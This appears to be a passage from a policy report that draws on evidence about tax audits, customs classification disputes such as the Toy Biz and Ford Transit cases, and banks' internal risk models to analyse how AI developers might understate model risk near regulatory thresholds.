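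*The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) explained the fall by treating an audit as a negotiation. Suppose a business owner could defend any tax bill between $80,000 and $100,000, depending on how she reads the rules. In a normal year she reports $90,000, because a lower figure might attract an audit. Once she knows an audit is coming, she has no reason to pay extra to avoid one, so she reports $80,000 as an opening bid and expects to settle higher. If she settles at $86,000, the state collects $4,000 less than it would have without the threat.

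This only works if the correct answer is arguable and the taxpayer has advisers who can argue it. An employee with one wage slip has nothing to negotiate. A large AI developer is closer to the business owner, because it has lawyers and specialists, and its thresholds contain words such as "many" and "significant". If it knew that an outside reviewer would examine every determination, it might start with a lower classification than it would without that review. The evidence for this effect is thin, though, since it comes from fewer than 600 rich Minnesotans, most of whom were in the control group.

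### The paper trail in Chile

The Danish and American studies are about individuals. When businesses trade, they create records of each other's transactions, and value added tax (VAT) gives them a reason to keep those records.

Suppose VAT is 20%. A sawmill sells wood to a carpenter for $100 plus $20 in tax. The carpenter makes a table and sells it to a family for $300 plus $60 in tax. He subtracts the $20 he paid the sawmill and sends the government the other $40. To subtract the $20, he needs a receipt from the sawmill, and that receipt makes it risky for the sawmill to hide the sale. The family can't subtract the tax it paid, so it has little use for a receipt, and the carpenter can hide his sale more safely than the sawmill can.

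*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested how paper trails affect tax reporting, using two randomised experiments that covered more than 400,000 Chilean firms. When the tax authority announced extra monitoring, firms changed their reporting less for sales that left a paper trail than for sales that didn't. This suggests that the trail was already deterring firms from misreporting those sales. The experiments took place in 2008, according to *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

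Enforcement also spread from firms to their suppliers, because firms gain from having a record of what they buy. A carpenter who expects an audit wants proper receipts for every purchase he claims, so the sawmill has to declare more of its sales. There is no such paper trail when neither side gains from a record, as when a family buys a table from the carpenter.

Pomeranz's results therefore support outside reporting, but only when the outsider has some reason to report the truth, or at least no reason to help hide it. A buyer and a seller who both save money by leaving a sale off the books can still do so.

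### Moving the lie in Ecuador

Checking one figure can also lead firms to misreport another. In Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that outside records showed more revenue than they had declared. Many firms raised their reported revenue in response, but they also raised their reported costs by nearly as much, so the government collected little extra tax (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017).

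For example, a firm might declare $100,000 in revenue and $80,000 in costs, and pay tax on a profit of $20,000. The tax authority then writes that customers and card companies have reported paying the firm $130,000. The firm can't easily deny this, so it amends its revenue to $130,000, but it also claims another $28,000 in costs. Its taxable profit is now $22,000, only $2,000 more than before.

Some of those costs may have been real. A firm that hides a sale often has to hide the related purchases too, because otherwise its costs would look too large for its reported revenue. But the authority had no good outside record of them, so it couldn't tell real costs from invented ones.

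Third-party reporting works well for wages because the employer's figure is almost all that's needed to work out the tax. It is seriously limited when the outside figure is only one of several that determine the tax, because a firm that wants to cheat can adjust the others.

### What random audits miss

Most of these findings depend on auditors detecting misreporting, and auditors miss a lot of it. In its 2014–2016 audits, the IRS found that understated income reduced individual income tax by $145 billion a year, then raised this estimate to $278 billion to account for what its examiners had probably missed. For one-person businesses, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

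To make the adjustment, the IRS compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. If some consistently find more than others on similar returns, it assumes the others are missing something and estimates what the best examiner would have found on every return. GAO points out that this estimate can be too low if no examiner can detect a certain trick, or too high if the examiner who finds the most is often mistaken, because the adjustment extends those mistakes to everyone else's cases.

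The 55% in the table is therefore not a direct count of hidden income. The pattern is much more certain than the number, because it also appears in Denmark and the Minnesota letters had the most effect where outside reporting was weakest.

The problem is worst among the richest taxpayers. Guyton and colleagues (2021) compared random audits with other evidence, including more specialised audits and records of people who had admitted to holding money abroad. They concluded that random audits rarely detect income hidden in offshore accounts or behind layers of partnerships, the methods rich people are most likely to use. A study based only on random audits would make the rich look more honest than they are.

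The IRS accepts part of this criticism. Its samples contain few people with incomes of $5 million or more, and the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) warns that a small sample may miss the handful of very large evaders. If one very rich filer in 1,000 hides an enormous sum, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of them. The estimates can also overstate evasion because they use the amounts that examiners recommend, which large corporations and rich taxpayers often get reduced on appeal.

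An examiner of AI models could face the same difficulty as an ordinary tax auditor examining an offshore trust. The developer's staff may know much better than the examiner does how to get a model to show its full ability. If the examiner finds nothing dangerous, that may reflect the examiner's limited skill more than the model's abilities.

### How long does an audit keep people honest?

Audits in Britain seem to make people report more honestly for some time afterwards, which makes each audit more valuable. Advani, Elming and Shaw studied people who file their own tax returns and whom the tax authority had picked at random for an audit. These people went on reporting more tax for several years. The effect faded sooner for income that varies a lot from year to year, such as profits from self-employment, than for steadier income.

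The most likely reason is that an audit gives the authority a reliable figure to compare with later returns. A landlord whose rent an auditor has confirmed at £12,000 would find it hard to justify reporting £6,000 for the same flat the next year. A builder's income varies more from year to year, so a lower figure is easier to explain. If audits had made people more honest or more frightened, the effect should have lasted about as long for both.

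Some people become less compliant after an audit. Gemmell and Ratto (2012) also used British data and found that people whom auditors had caught became more compliant, while those who had been compliant became less so, possibly because they had overestimated what auditors could find. In laboratory experiments, some people also cheat more just after an audit because they think a second one is unlikely to follow so soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters because they believe no shell will land in the same place twice.

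Corporations may make that calculation more carefully. DeBacker and colleagues (2015) found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then became less so. This would make sense if companies don't expect another audit soon and grow more cautious as the next one approaches. The IRS doesn't choose corporations for audit at random, so whatever prompted the audit could explain part of the pattern. Aggressive tax planning can also be legal.

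The corporate result is a better guide for AI than the one about British landlords. An audit of one model gives a reviewer a baseline, but the developer may replace that model within months with a much more capable one. The reviewer can't treat the old audit as evidence about the new model, whereas a tax inspector can use last year's rent to judge this year's.

### Who else could report on an AI model?

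People report their wages honestly because their employer already keeps the figure for its own accounts, sends it to the tax authority every year, and links it to an identified person. Nobody does all three for AI models, but several outsiders have relevant facts, and a law could require them to send some of these to an authority.

| Who | What they could report | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
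| Cloud providers | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | What it trained on them, or what the model can do |
| Outside testers | How the model did on the tests they ran | The developer's private results, and models they never received |
| Customers | What a released model does in everyday work | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Victims of an incident | How an attack unfolded and what it damaged | Often, which model was responsible |

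Computing power is the closest thing to a wage. A cloud provider has to meter its chips to send a bill, so it already has a record that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the most the developer could have done is

10,000 × 10^15 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 8.64 × 10^25 operations.

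This is below the American threshold of 10^26, so the bill alone is enough to rule out the rental having taken a model over it. With 20,000 chips, the maximum would be about 1.7 × 10^26, but chips rarely run at full speed during training. At 40% of full speed, the real total would be about 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The authority would then need the developer's own logs to determine the real total and whether the developer had trained one large model or several small ones.

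A developer could split its training between two providers, neither of which would see the whole. If both providers identified the customer, an AI authority could add up the two bills, as tax authorities add up the wages of people with two jobs. A developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, is harder to check because nobody sends it a bill. Its chip suppliers could report what they sold it, but not how it used the chips.

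The providers' motives matter too, as they did in Chile. A cloud company has no obvious reason to understate a customer's use if it charges for that use. But some cloud companies have invested billions in the developers they supply, and they would lose money if a high classification delayed a model. That could give them a reason to understate use, much as a family firm might have a reason to understate the wages of the owner's son.

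Outside testers come closer to answering the question that determines a model's category, but they usually depend on the developer for access. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI published the US government's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress after tens of hours in its system card. An employer's wage report is valuable partly because the employee can't stop it. A tester's results would have the same value only if they went to the authority and the developer at the same time, whether or not the developer liked them.

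Customers and victims can report things the developer missed, but usually only after a release or an accident. A security company that uses a model every day may notice the model finding flaws that the developer's tests didn't suggest it could. Hugging Face could describe the July break-in to its systems, but it could not have told an authority what OpenAI's unreleased model had scored in testing, or whether OpenAI's safety group had discussed a Critical rating.

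Even with all these reports, the developer would still make most of the judgments. Outsiders don't see how hard it tried to elicit a dangerous ability, which tests it abandoned, or what its staff thought of the results. The Ecuadorian firms' behavior suggests that a developer that can't dispute its computing total could still put less effort into elicitation. One that can't dispute an outside tester's score could argue that the test was too easy, or that the threshold requires something else as well. OpenAI made the latter argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, whose High rating in cybersecurity it didn't dispute. The argument may have been sincere, just as some of the Ecuadorian firms' costs may have been real.

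Outside reporting would help least with a model that a developer uses only internally. A cloud provider might notice a large training run but would learn nothing about the result. That leaves the developer's employees, who would be reporting on the company that pays them.

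## What do customs disputes show about errors and manoeuvres at category lines?

When neighbouring tariff categories carry very different duties, importers have a reason to get their goods into the cheaper one. They may find a fair reading of an unclear rule, redesign the product, or lie about what it is. American courts have been distinguishing between these since the nineteenth century. A developer whose model is close to a risk threshold has much the same options.

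### How importers classify goods

*Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (Grainger, 2024) describes the Harmonized System, a list of numbered categories on which over 200 countries base their tariffs. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the next two the heading and the next two the subheading. For example, live horses have the heading 0101, and pure-bred breeding horses have the subheading 0101.21. Each country can add its own digits after these.

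Every product has exactly one correct code, and importers find it by applying six rules in order. Under the first rule, they start with the wording of the headings and the official notes. Later rules cover unfinished goods and mixtures, and usually assign goods that seem to fit two headings to the more specific one. The results can be surprising. White chocolate counts as sugar confectionery because it contains cocoa butter but no cocoa, and an electric toothbrush counts as a household appliance.

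Since 1993, American law has required importers to use "reasonable care" when they classify and value their goods. Customs can still reject the classification, but an importer who took reasonable care and got it wrong normally pays the correct duty without a penalty. California's good-faith exception for AI developers works similarly.

Importers often misclassify goods. Canada's Auditor General estimated that 20% of the goods entering the country in the 2015–16 fiscal year had the wrong code, according to Grainger. The estimate doesn't separate lies from mistakes, or show how often the wrong code saved the importer money. Still, the rate is high for a system with published rules and physical goods that anyone can examine. AI developers work with vaguer categories, but they also put far more effort into each decision.

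### Were the X-Men dolls or toys?

In 1993 and 1994 the American company Toy Biz imported action figures of Marvel comic-book characters from China. Judge Ridgway counted about 90 of them in an early opinion on the case. Customs classified the figures as dolls, which carried a 12% duty. Toy Biz wanted them classified as toys representing "animals or non-human creatures", which carried a 6.8% duty. On a $1 million shipment, the difference would be $52,000.

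The heading for dolls covered "dolls representing only human beings". Customs argued that the figures had human faces, limbs and muscles, and also a sex, a race and sometimes a nationality. It said a few claws or robotic arms didn't turn them into something else, and it relied on older cases in which courts had interpreted "doll" broadly enough to include G.I. Joe. Toy Biz stressed the word "only" and cited official notes that put angels, robots and devils among the other toys, even if they look mostly human.

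Judge Barzilay (2003), in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, agreed with the company that its action figures were not dolls. The American tariff had added the words "representing only human beings" in 1989, so the older cases no longer settled the question. "Representing" also had to mean more than "resembling", because under the notes some non-human toys could resemble people. A single non-human feature, such as Wolverine's claws, was enough to keep a figure from being classified as a doll.

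Not every figure had such a feature. Kingpin is a huge man who wears a suit and has no superhuman powers, but the judge found his proportions freakish enough, given the stories he comes from, to make him a non-human toy. She called Mole Man "truly a close call". Customs had struggled too, and had once classified a troll as a toy and an elf as a doll. Toy Biz lost on one product, a jumping doll called Jumpsie that came with a trampoline. The company had called it a toy set, but the judge ruled that it was a doll with accessories.

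Kidscreen's *Quick Hits* (2003) reported that Toy Biz would get money back after a six-year court battle. The final opinion was the fourth in the case and came about nine years after the imports. By then both categories were duty-free, so the classification mattered only for old shipments.

This was an honest disagreement. Toy Biz had a financial motive for its reading, but it hid nothing, and by the end the two sides agreed on the facts about the figures and disagreed only about what the words meant. The dispute between OpenAI and its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex was much the same. If a court took nine years to rule on an AI model, the model would be long obsolete, but the court's interpretation of the threshold could still bind developers of later models.

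### Designing goods to fit a category

Importers can also change the goods to suit the tariff, which customs lawyers call tariff engineering. The U.S. Court of International Trade reviewed the history of this practice in a 2017 ruling on Ford's vans. In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to darken its sugar with molasses to avoid the higher duty on lighter sugar, as long as the importer showed the goods honestly to customs. Ten years later, in *Seeberger v. Farwell*, it allowed a manufacturer to mix 6% cotton into woollen garments to avoid the duty on pure wool.

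In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), the Supreme Court went further. A woman had worn 37 pearls as a necklace before they entered the country loose, and she had them restrung into one afterwards. The Court ruled that they should be taxed as loose pearls because the duty depended on the condition of the goods on arrival.

But the Court would not accept "disguise or artifice". In *Falk v. Robertson* (1890), an importer had packed good tobacco inside a bale of inferior tobacco and tried to pay the lower duty on the whole bale. That declaration was false because some of the tobacco was still good, whereas the sugar in *Merritt* really was dark and the garments in *Seeberger* really did contain cotton.

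Temporary changes are harder to judge. A company called Heartland imported sugar syrup containing molasses, which kept the syrup outside a quota, and extracted the molasses after import. Customs approved this, then reversed its decision after American sugar producers objected. In 2001 an appeals court sided with Customs, based on the meaning of one phrase in the tariff. One of its judges added that Heartland had created "a fictitious product", since adding and then removing the molasses had no other purpose. The trade court rejected that reasoning in 2017. It feared that officers would have to investigate the motive behind every manufacturing step, although the law was meant to give them as little discretion as possible.

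### Ford's rear seats

Starting in 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from its factory in Turkey. The American duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vehicles. For a van worth $20,000, the duty would be $500 at the passenger rate or $5,000 at the cargo rate.

Ford built each van to order. When a customer ordered a two-seat cargo van, Ford imported it with a second row of seats and declared it as a passenger vehicle. After the van cleared customs, but before it left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats, covered the footwells with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. The seats were then recycled or discarded. Customs found that removing them took less than a minute.

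Ford steadily cut the cost of these seats by removing the headrests, the folding mechanism and some of the wires that support a passenger's back, using cheaper fabric, and no longer painting the visible metal. An engineer wrote in a 2010 email that the seats "will be scrapped in US, will not be used anytime".

Customs took almost three years to notice the practice. Between March 2010 and November 2012, it settled the duty on 477 entries of Transit Connects declared as passenger vehicles, according to the trade court. It never reviewed 446 of them (93%), and no import specialist physically inspected the vehicles in the other 31. Customs also checked Ford's documents for at least 19 entries and found eight of those entries compliant. It discovered the practice in the winter of 2011–12, during a training review for a new specialist at the port of Baltimore. A supervisor noticed that the passenger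 and cargo versions seemed to differ only in the rear seat, and officers went to look at a van.

In January 2013 Customs ruled that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford sued, and the trade court ruled in its favour in 2017. The court held that the vans had working rear seats when they arrived, and that what Ford did with them later was irrelevant, as with the pearls.

Two years later the appeals court reversed this on the same undisputed facts. Wallach (2019), in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, reasoned that the lower-duty category covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and that applying those words requires asking what the vehicle is for. The body and engine supported Ford's case, since the van shared its chassis with the Ford Focus, a passenger car. But the rear had no airbags, vents or speakers, and part of the metal floor was bare. Before building the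 vans, Ford had also hired a company to strip the seats, and it advertised them as cargo vans. Its market research had found that the vans had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle".

Wallach called the seats a "sham" but left open whether they were an illegal disguise, because the category's wording was enough to decide the case. He also described the category as one of very few tariff headings in which intended use matters even though the wording contains no explicit use test. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on the legal blog Customs Law, therefore told importers that the law on tariff engineering had not changed.

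The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* page. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the dispute, which concerned vans it had begun importing 15 years earlier. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) put the unpaid duties at about $183.5 million of that sum and the penalties at slightly less. Ford must also ask Customs for a ruling before importing certain new vehicles.

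The U.S. government alleged that Ford had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vehicles, according to the Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. The payment covers both allegations, so the seats can't account for all of it. No court found Ford liable. The company "strongly disagrees" with much of the government's account, according to The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

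Ford's conduct falls somewhere between the darkened sugar and the hidden tobacco. Officers could see the seats, and one court found the plan lawful. But Ford's declaration gave Customs no reason to suspect that the seats would soon be scrapped, and almost nobody checked. The old rule that an importer may design goods as it likes if it shows them honestly depends on someone examining them.

### Counting the missing imports

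Court cases involve only importers who get caught or choose to fight, so economists estimate how common evasion is by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. If Hong Kong records $10 million of chairs leaving for China and China records only $7 million arriving, some chairs may have entered under another name, at a false price or without any declaration.

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) made this comparison for about 1,660 products in 1998. For each additional percentage point of Chinese tax on a product (tariff plus value added tax), the gap between the two records was about 3% wider. If China recorded $90 of every $100 of a product taxed at 30%, it would on average have recorded about $67 of every $100 of one taxed at 40%.

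The average tax rate was 36%. At that rate, one more percentage point raises the tax on each declared dollar by 1/36, or about 2.8%, but reduces the declared value by about 3%. Fisman and Wei concluded that a further increase would probably lower revenue. Their result conflicts with Yitzhaki's model, which predicts less evasion at higher tax rates.

To detect misclassification, Fisman and Wei looked at the taxes on similar products, defined as those under the same four-digit heading. Suppose two products are both taxed at 40%, but one has neighbours taxed at 20% and the other has neighbours taxed at 40%. Only the importer of the first product gains by declaring it under a neighbour's code. More trade went missing where the neighbours' taxes were lower, by roughly 3% to 5% for each percentage point. Quantities followed the same pattern. Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported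 their total quantities once they allowed for relabelling, so many of the missing goods had probably been declared as lower-taxed products.

The clearest example is furniture, where the highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit heading differed by 20 percentage points on average in 1996. The gap was 64% larger for the products with the highest tax. After China introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, importers no longer had a reason to declare one piece of furniture as another, and that difference fell to about 3%.

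### What else could cause the gap?

A gap between two countries' records doesn't prove evasion by itself. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, and customs services tend to watch imports more closely. Hong Kong also handles many goods from elsewhere, and China sometimes recorded these as coming from Hong Kong. This was common enough in Fisman and Wei's data that, for the average product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exports to China.

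But none of these errors should grow as the tax rises, so the evidence for evasion is the link between the gap and the tax. Fisman and Wei could check this further because many imports were exempt from tariffs. The link disappeared for products that were fully exempt.

Trade records can't show whether importers were lying. An importer who always picks the cheaper of two defensible codes produces the same records as one who knowingly uses a false code. If Hong Kong had recorded X-Men figures as dolls and China had recorded them as toys, the mismatch would have looked like evasion.

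The method has given different results elsewhere. Javorcik and Narciso, in *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs*, compared German exports to ten Eastern European countries with those countries' import records from 1992 to 2003. In eight of the ten, the gap between the two grew with the tariff. Where the tariff was one percentage point higher, the gap was 0.4% larger for standard goods, such as those traded on exchanges, and 1.7% larger for goods that vary in quality and have no reference price, which makes false prices harder for customs officers to spot. Javorcik and Narciso found no sign of misclassification, possibly because tariffs were much lower than in China, so importers had less to gain by declaring goods under a similar product's code.

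Importers also switch to other ways of evading tariffs when customs blocks one. Javorcik and Narciso, in *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, studied 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1996 and 2008. New members must normally accept the price on the exporter's invoice, which makes it harder for a corrupt officer to approve a false one. Before a country joined, a tariff ten points higher was associated with a 6.5% larger price gap, but this link disappeared afterwards. In Ecuador, which had five extra years to adopt the rule, the link disappeared only after those years ended. However, importers began to under-report quantities, and there were some signs of more misclassification, so total evasion stayed about the same.

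American importers have had more to gain from misclassification since June 2025, when the United States doubled its tariff on most imported steel and aluminium from 25% to 50%. In May, the Justice Department had made trade and customs fraud a priority for its criminal prosecutors, so misclassification probably became riskier too. The Chinese estimate can't be used to predict the combined effect, because it comes from a different customs service in the 1990s. Trade records for 2025 will also be hard to interpret, since American tariffs changed several times that year and importers rush goods in before an increase.

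### Staying under an AI threshold

A developer whose model is near a threshold could try any of the importers' methods. Whether that defeats the rule depends on what the threshold measures and whether the change lasts.

A developer that planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9 × 10^25 so that the American law, with its threshold of 10^26, would not cover the run, much as the garment maker added just enough cotton. The rule has done roughly what legislators wanted if the shorter run produces a weaker model, but it has failed if better algorithms make that model just as capable, even though nobody has lied or broken the rule.

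The developer could also split the work between two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each, say one that finds software flaws and one that writes attacks. Neither reaches the threshold, but software could connect them into one system. American courts faced a similar problem with shotguns in the 1890s, as the trade court noted in the Ford case. In one case an importer imported the stocks and arranged for someone else to import the barrels, and the Supreme Court accepted that the stocks weren't guns. In another case the stocks and barrels came on the same ship for the same importer, and an appeals court taxed them as complete guns. An AI law could follow the second case by adding up the training operations of models that a developer designs to work together. Splitting the work matters less under a capability threshold, provided that the developer tests the combined system.

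A weapons threshold exists to keep dangerous abilities under control, so restricting a model can serve its purpose. If a developer removes dangerous virology from the training data and the model really can't help anyone make a weapon, a low rating is correct, even if the developer did it to avoid expensive safeguards. By contrast, adding a little cotton to avoid a tariff on pure wool probably frustrates the tariff's purpose, which is to raise money or protect wool producers.

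But some restrictions, like Ford's seats, are easy to remove. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but the model would still have the ability to answer them, and a user with a copy might undo the refusals with a few hundred dollars of further training. A developer could also test a restricted version and then use an unrestricted one inside the company, which would be close to stripping the seats after customs has cleared the van. A reviewer could ask how much it would cost to restore the ability, and whether the developer already plans to do so. OpenAI's policy of testing versions that almost never refuse partly addresses this problem.

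Regulators could also make the manoeuvre less rewarding. China did this for furniture by taxing every kind alike, but uniform safeguards for AI would burden harmless models or leave dangerous ones with too little protection. Smaller steps between categories would be more practical. If developers had to add some safeguards well below the threshold and a few more on reaching it, they would gain less by staying just underneath. However, each extra step would create another line to dispute.

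### What could a court examine?

Judge Barzilay had samples of most of the action figures. Her sample of Mole Man had purple hair while the packaging showed brown, and she could see that the colour made no difference. In 2012 the Baltimore officers could determine what a Transit Connect was by looking at one in person.

A judge can't see an AI model's ability that way and has to rely on tests, where a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If the government's expert got the model to do something dangerous, the developer could still reply that its own testers had made an honest effort to do the same and failed. A plastic toy from 1994 also stays the same, whereas the developer might have changed or retired the model by the time of the hearing.

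A court may therefore have to rely on records of what the developer knew and intended. The structure of Ford's van favoured the company, but Ford lost partly because the court also had the engineer's email, the market research and the contract to remove the seats. In a dispute over a model, the equivalents would be training plans, messages between testers, and results from every version the developer tried. The developer holds all of these records, and a court can use them only if the developer kept them.

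## What happens when the firm's own risk model supplies the answer?

Large banks build the statistical models that estimate how risky their loans and trades are, and regulators use the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold. AI developers likewise design most of the tests that determine how they classify their models. Banks are the closest precedent for AI in this respect, and economists have compared banks' estimates with what happened later. Banks often reported too little risk, especially when a low estimate benefited them most.

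### How a low estimate saves money

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. Shareholders would often prefer the bank to hold little capital, partly because governments protect depositors and sometimes rescue failing banks, which leaves other people to bear some of the losses. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount.

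Under Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, a bank needed €8 million of capital for an ordinary €100 million company loan, however risky the company was. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and an official formula converts that chance into a risk weight. The capital requirement is then

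loan × risk weight × 8%.

If a bank estimates a 0.38% chance of default, the risk weight for a typical unsecured loan is about 65%, so a €100 million loan requires about €5.2 million of capital. At 0.54%, the risk weight is about 76% and the loan requires €6.1 million. A bank that reports the lower estimate therefore needs €0.9 million less capital, enough to support about €17 million of similar loans. The risk-weight formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in their estimated chance of default saves the most capital.

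It takes thousands of loans to detect a bias in the estimates, because any one borrower will almost certainly get through the year without defaulting, whichever estimate is right.

### Two sets of estimates from the same German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly very large, chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show it had already used the model internally for three years. The 45 banks therefore switched one group of loans at a time. Meanwhile, they estimated default risk for the remaining loans, but those estimates didn't yet affect their capital requirements.

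| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated default risk only where doing so lowered their capital requirements. Differences between borrowers can't explain this, because when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the default estimate used to set capital was 22% to 29% lower than the one that wasn't. The error was largest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, they predicted that 0.06% of loans would default, and 0.53% did. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

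The financial crisis probably isn't the main cause either. The banks underestimated defaults in every year, including the recovery, and their estimates for the other loans were about right or slightly too high. They also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Supervisors didn't see the interest rates. An AI authority could make a similar check by comparing how a developer classifies a model with what the developer tells customers and investors about it.

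The bias was larger in loans that banks issued after the reform, perhaps because staff left out unfavourable information that required judgment, such as doubts about a firm's management. Banks didn't suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers, a change supervisors would have noticed, and Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud.

Some of the bias could have arisen without any bank deliberately lowering its estimates. If five banks estimate a firm's risk and the one with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan, that bank wins the business and its estimate is the one recorded. The recorded estimates can therefore be too low even if each bank is right on average. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested several versions of a model, released the one with the lowest danger score, and assumed that score was accurate.

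### Different banks, same borrower

American banks often share a large loan, so several of them estimate one borrower's chance of default at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), describes the data, which cover 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it.

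The average default estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change the capital requirement by about a third. The link between a bank's capital and its estimates was stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check the estimates against. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so the estimates seem to have left out things the banks knew.

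This comparison shows which banks were more optimistic than their peers, but not which were right. If every bank underestimated a borrower's risk by the same amount, it would not detect the error.

### Trading losses can be checked every day

A bank estimates a daily loss that its trading business should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors then count how often losses exceed that estimate. This check, called back-testing, works much faster for trading than for loans because trading produces a new result every day.

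Suppose the estimate, scaled up to ten days as the rules required, is €100 million. A bank with up to four breaches in the past year had to hold three times that amount, or €300 million. The multiplier rose with further breaches, to a maximum of four at ten breaches. A bank that reported €70 million instead would hold €210 million. If its losses follow a bell curve, it should expect about 13 breaches a year instead of two or three, so supervisors would probably notice. But even with the highest multiplier it would hold only €280 million, less than the €300 million held by an honest bank with the same trades, so extra scrutiny would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

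*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in North America and Europe between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter. The comparison allowed for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks.

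Banks' models might still have got worse by coincidence just as their equity fell. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the threshold of five breaches. Those just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter. A bank over the threshold already faces most of the extra scrutiny that breaches bring, so it has less reason to be careful. Banks with bad models are also more likely to be over the threshold, but it is hard to see why model quality would drop so sharply at the fifth breach. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only 16 banks.

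An AI developer's equivalent of scarce capital might be a shortage of cash or a rival's imminent launch. The banking evidence suggests that reviewers should be most sceptical of low risk ratings at such times.

### What supervisors changed

Supervisors also began to compare banks directly. Plosser and Santos describe a British exercise in which banks assessed the same hypothetical loans differently. American regulators expanded their data on shared loans in 2009 for the same purpose. But a bank that expects to be compared may report what it thinks the others will say instead of what it believes.

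The European Central Bank (ECB) went further and sent inspectors to examine the models. The ECB (2021) reported that 200 investigations at 65 banks produced over 5,000 findings. It also reported that risk-weighted assets (the sum of each loan or other asset multiplied by its risk weight) rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models it investigated. At a capital requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion more capital. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so an increase this large suggests that the banks' models tended to underestimate risk, though inspectors may also have added safety margins where data were limited.

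Many of the flaws had little to do with saving capital. The ECB found about 900 problems, over a quarter of them severe, in 31 banks' trading models, but fixing them added only €11 billion to risk-weighted assets, according to *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*.

Basel III, the next international agreement, limits how much a bank can gain from its own model. Once its "output floor" is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the bank's models say €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. A bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate below €72.5 million, but it can still gain by lowering it from €100 million to that level. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate.

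### The case for internal models, and the rules in 2026

Without internal models, regulators would have to go back to broad categories. Under Basel I, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a shaky company that paid more interest, so it had a reason to choose the shaky one. The German models did contain useful information. Their estimates were too low overall, but they were slightly better at separating borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't when they were used to set capital than when they weren't. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those as well.

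Defenders argue that supervisors have now repaired the models. Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said in the ECB's announcement that the review confirmed banks could implement internal models consistently. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports a similar argument from December 2026, that the output floor should change because the review and later repairs have already dealt with the variation between banks.

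The floor would be expensive for European banks. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in their risk-weighted assets at 8% by 2033. The EU is considering how to soften the floor. Of the options, making the temporary relief permanent would help banks most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

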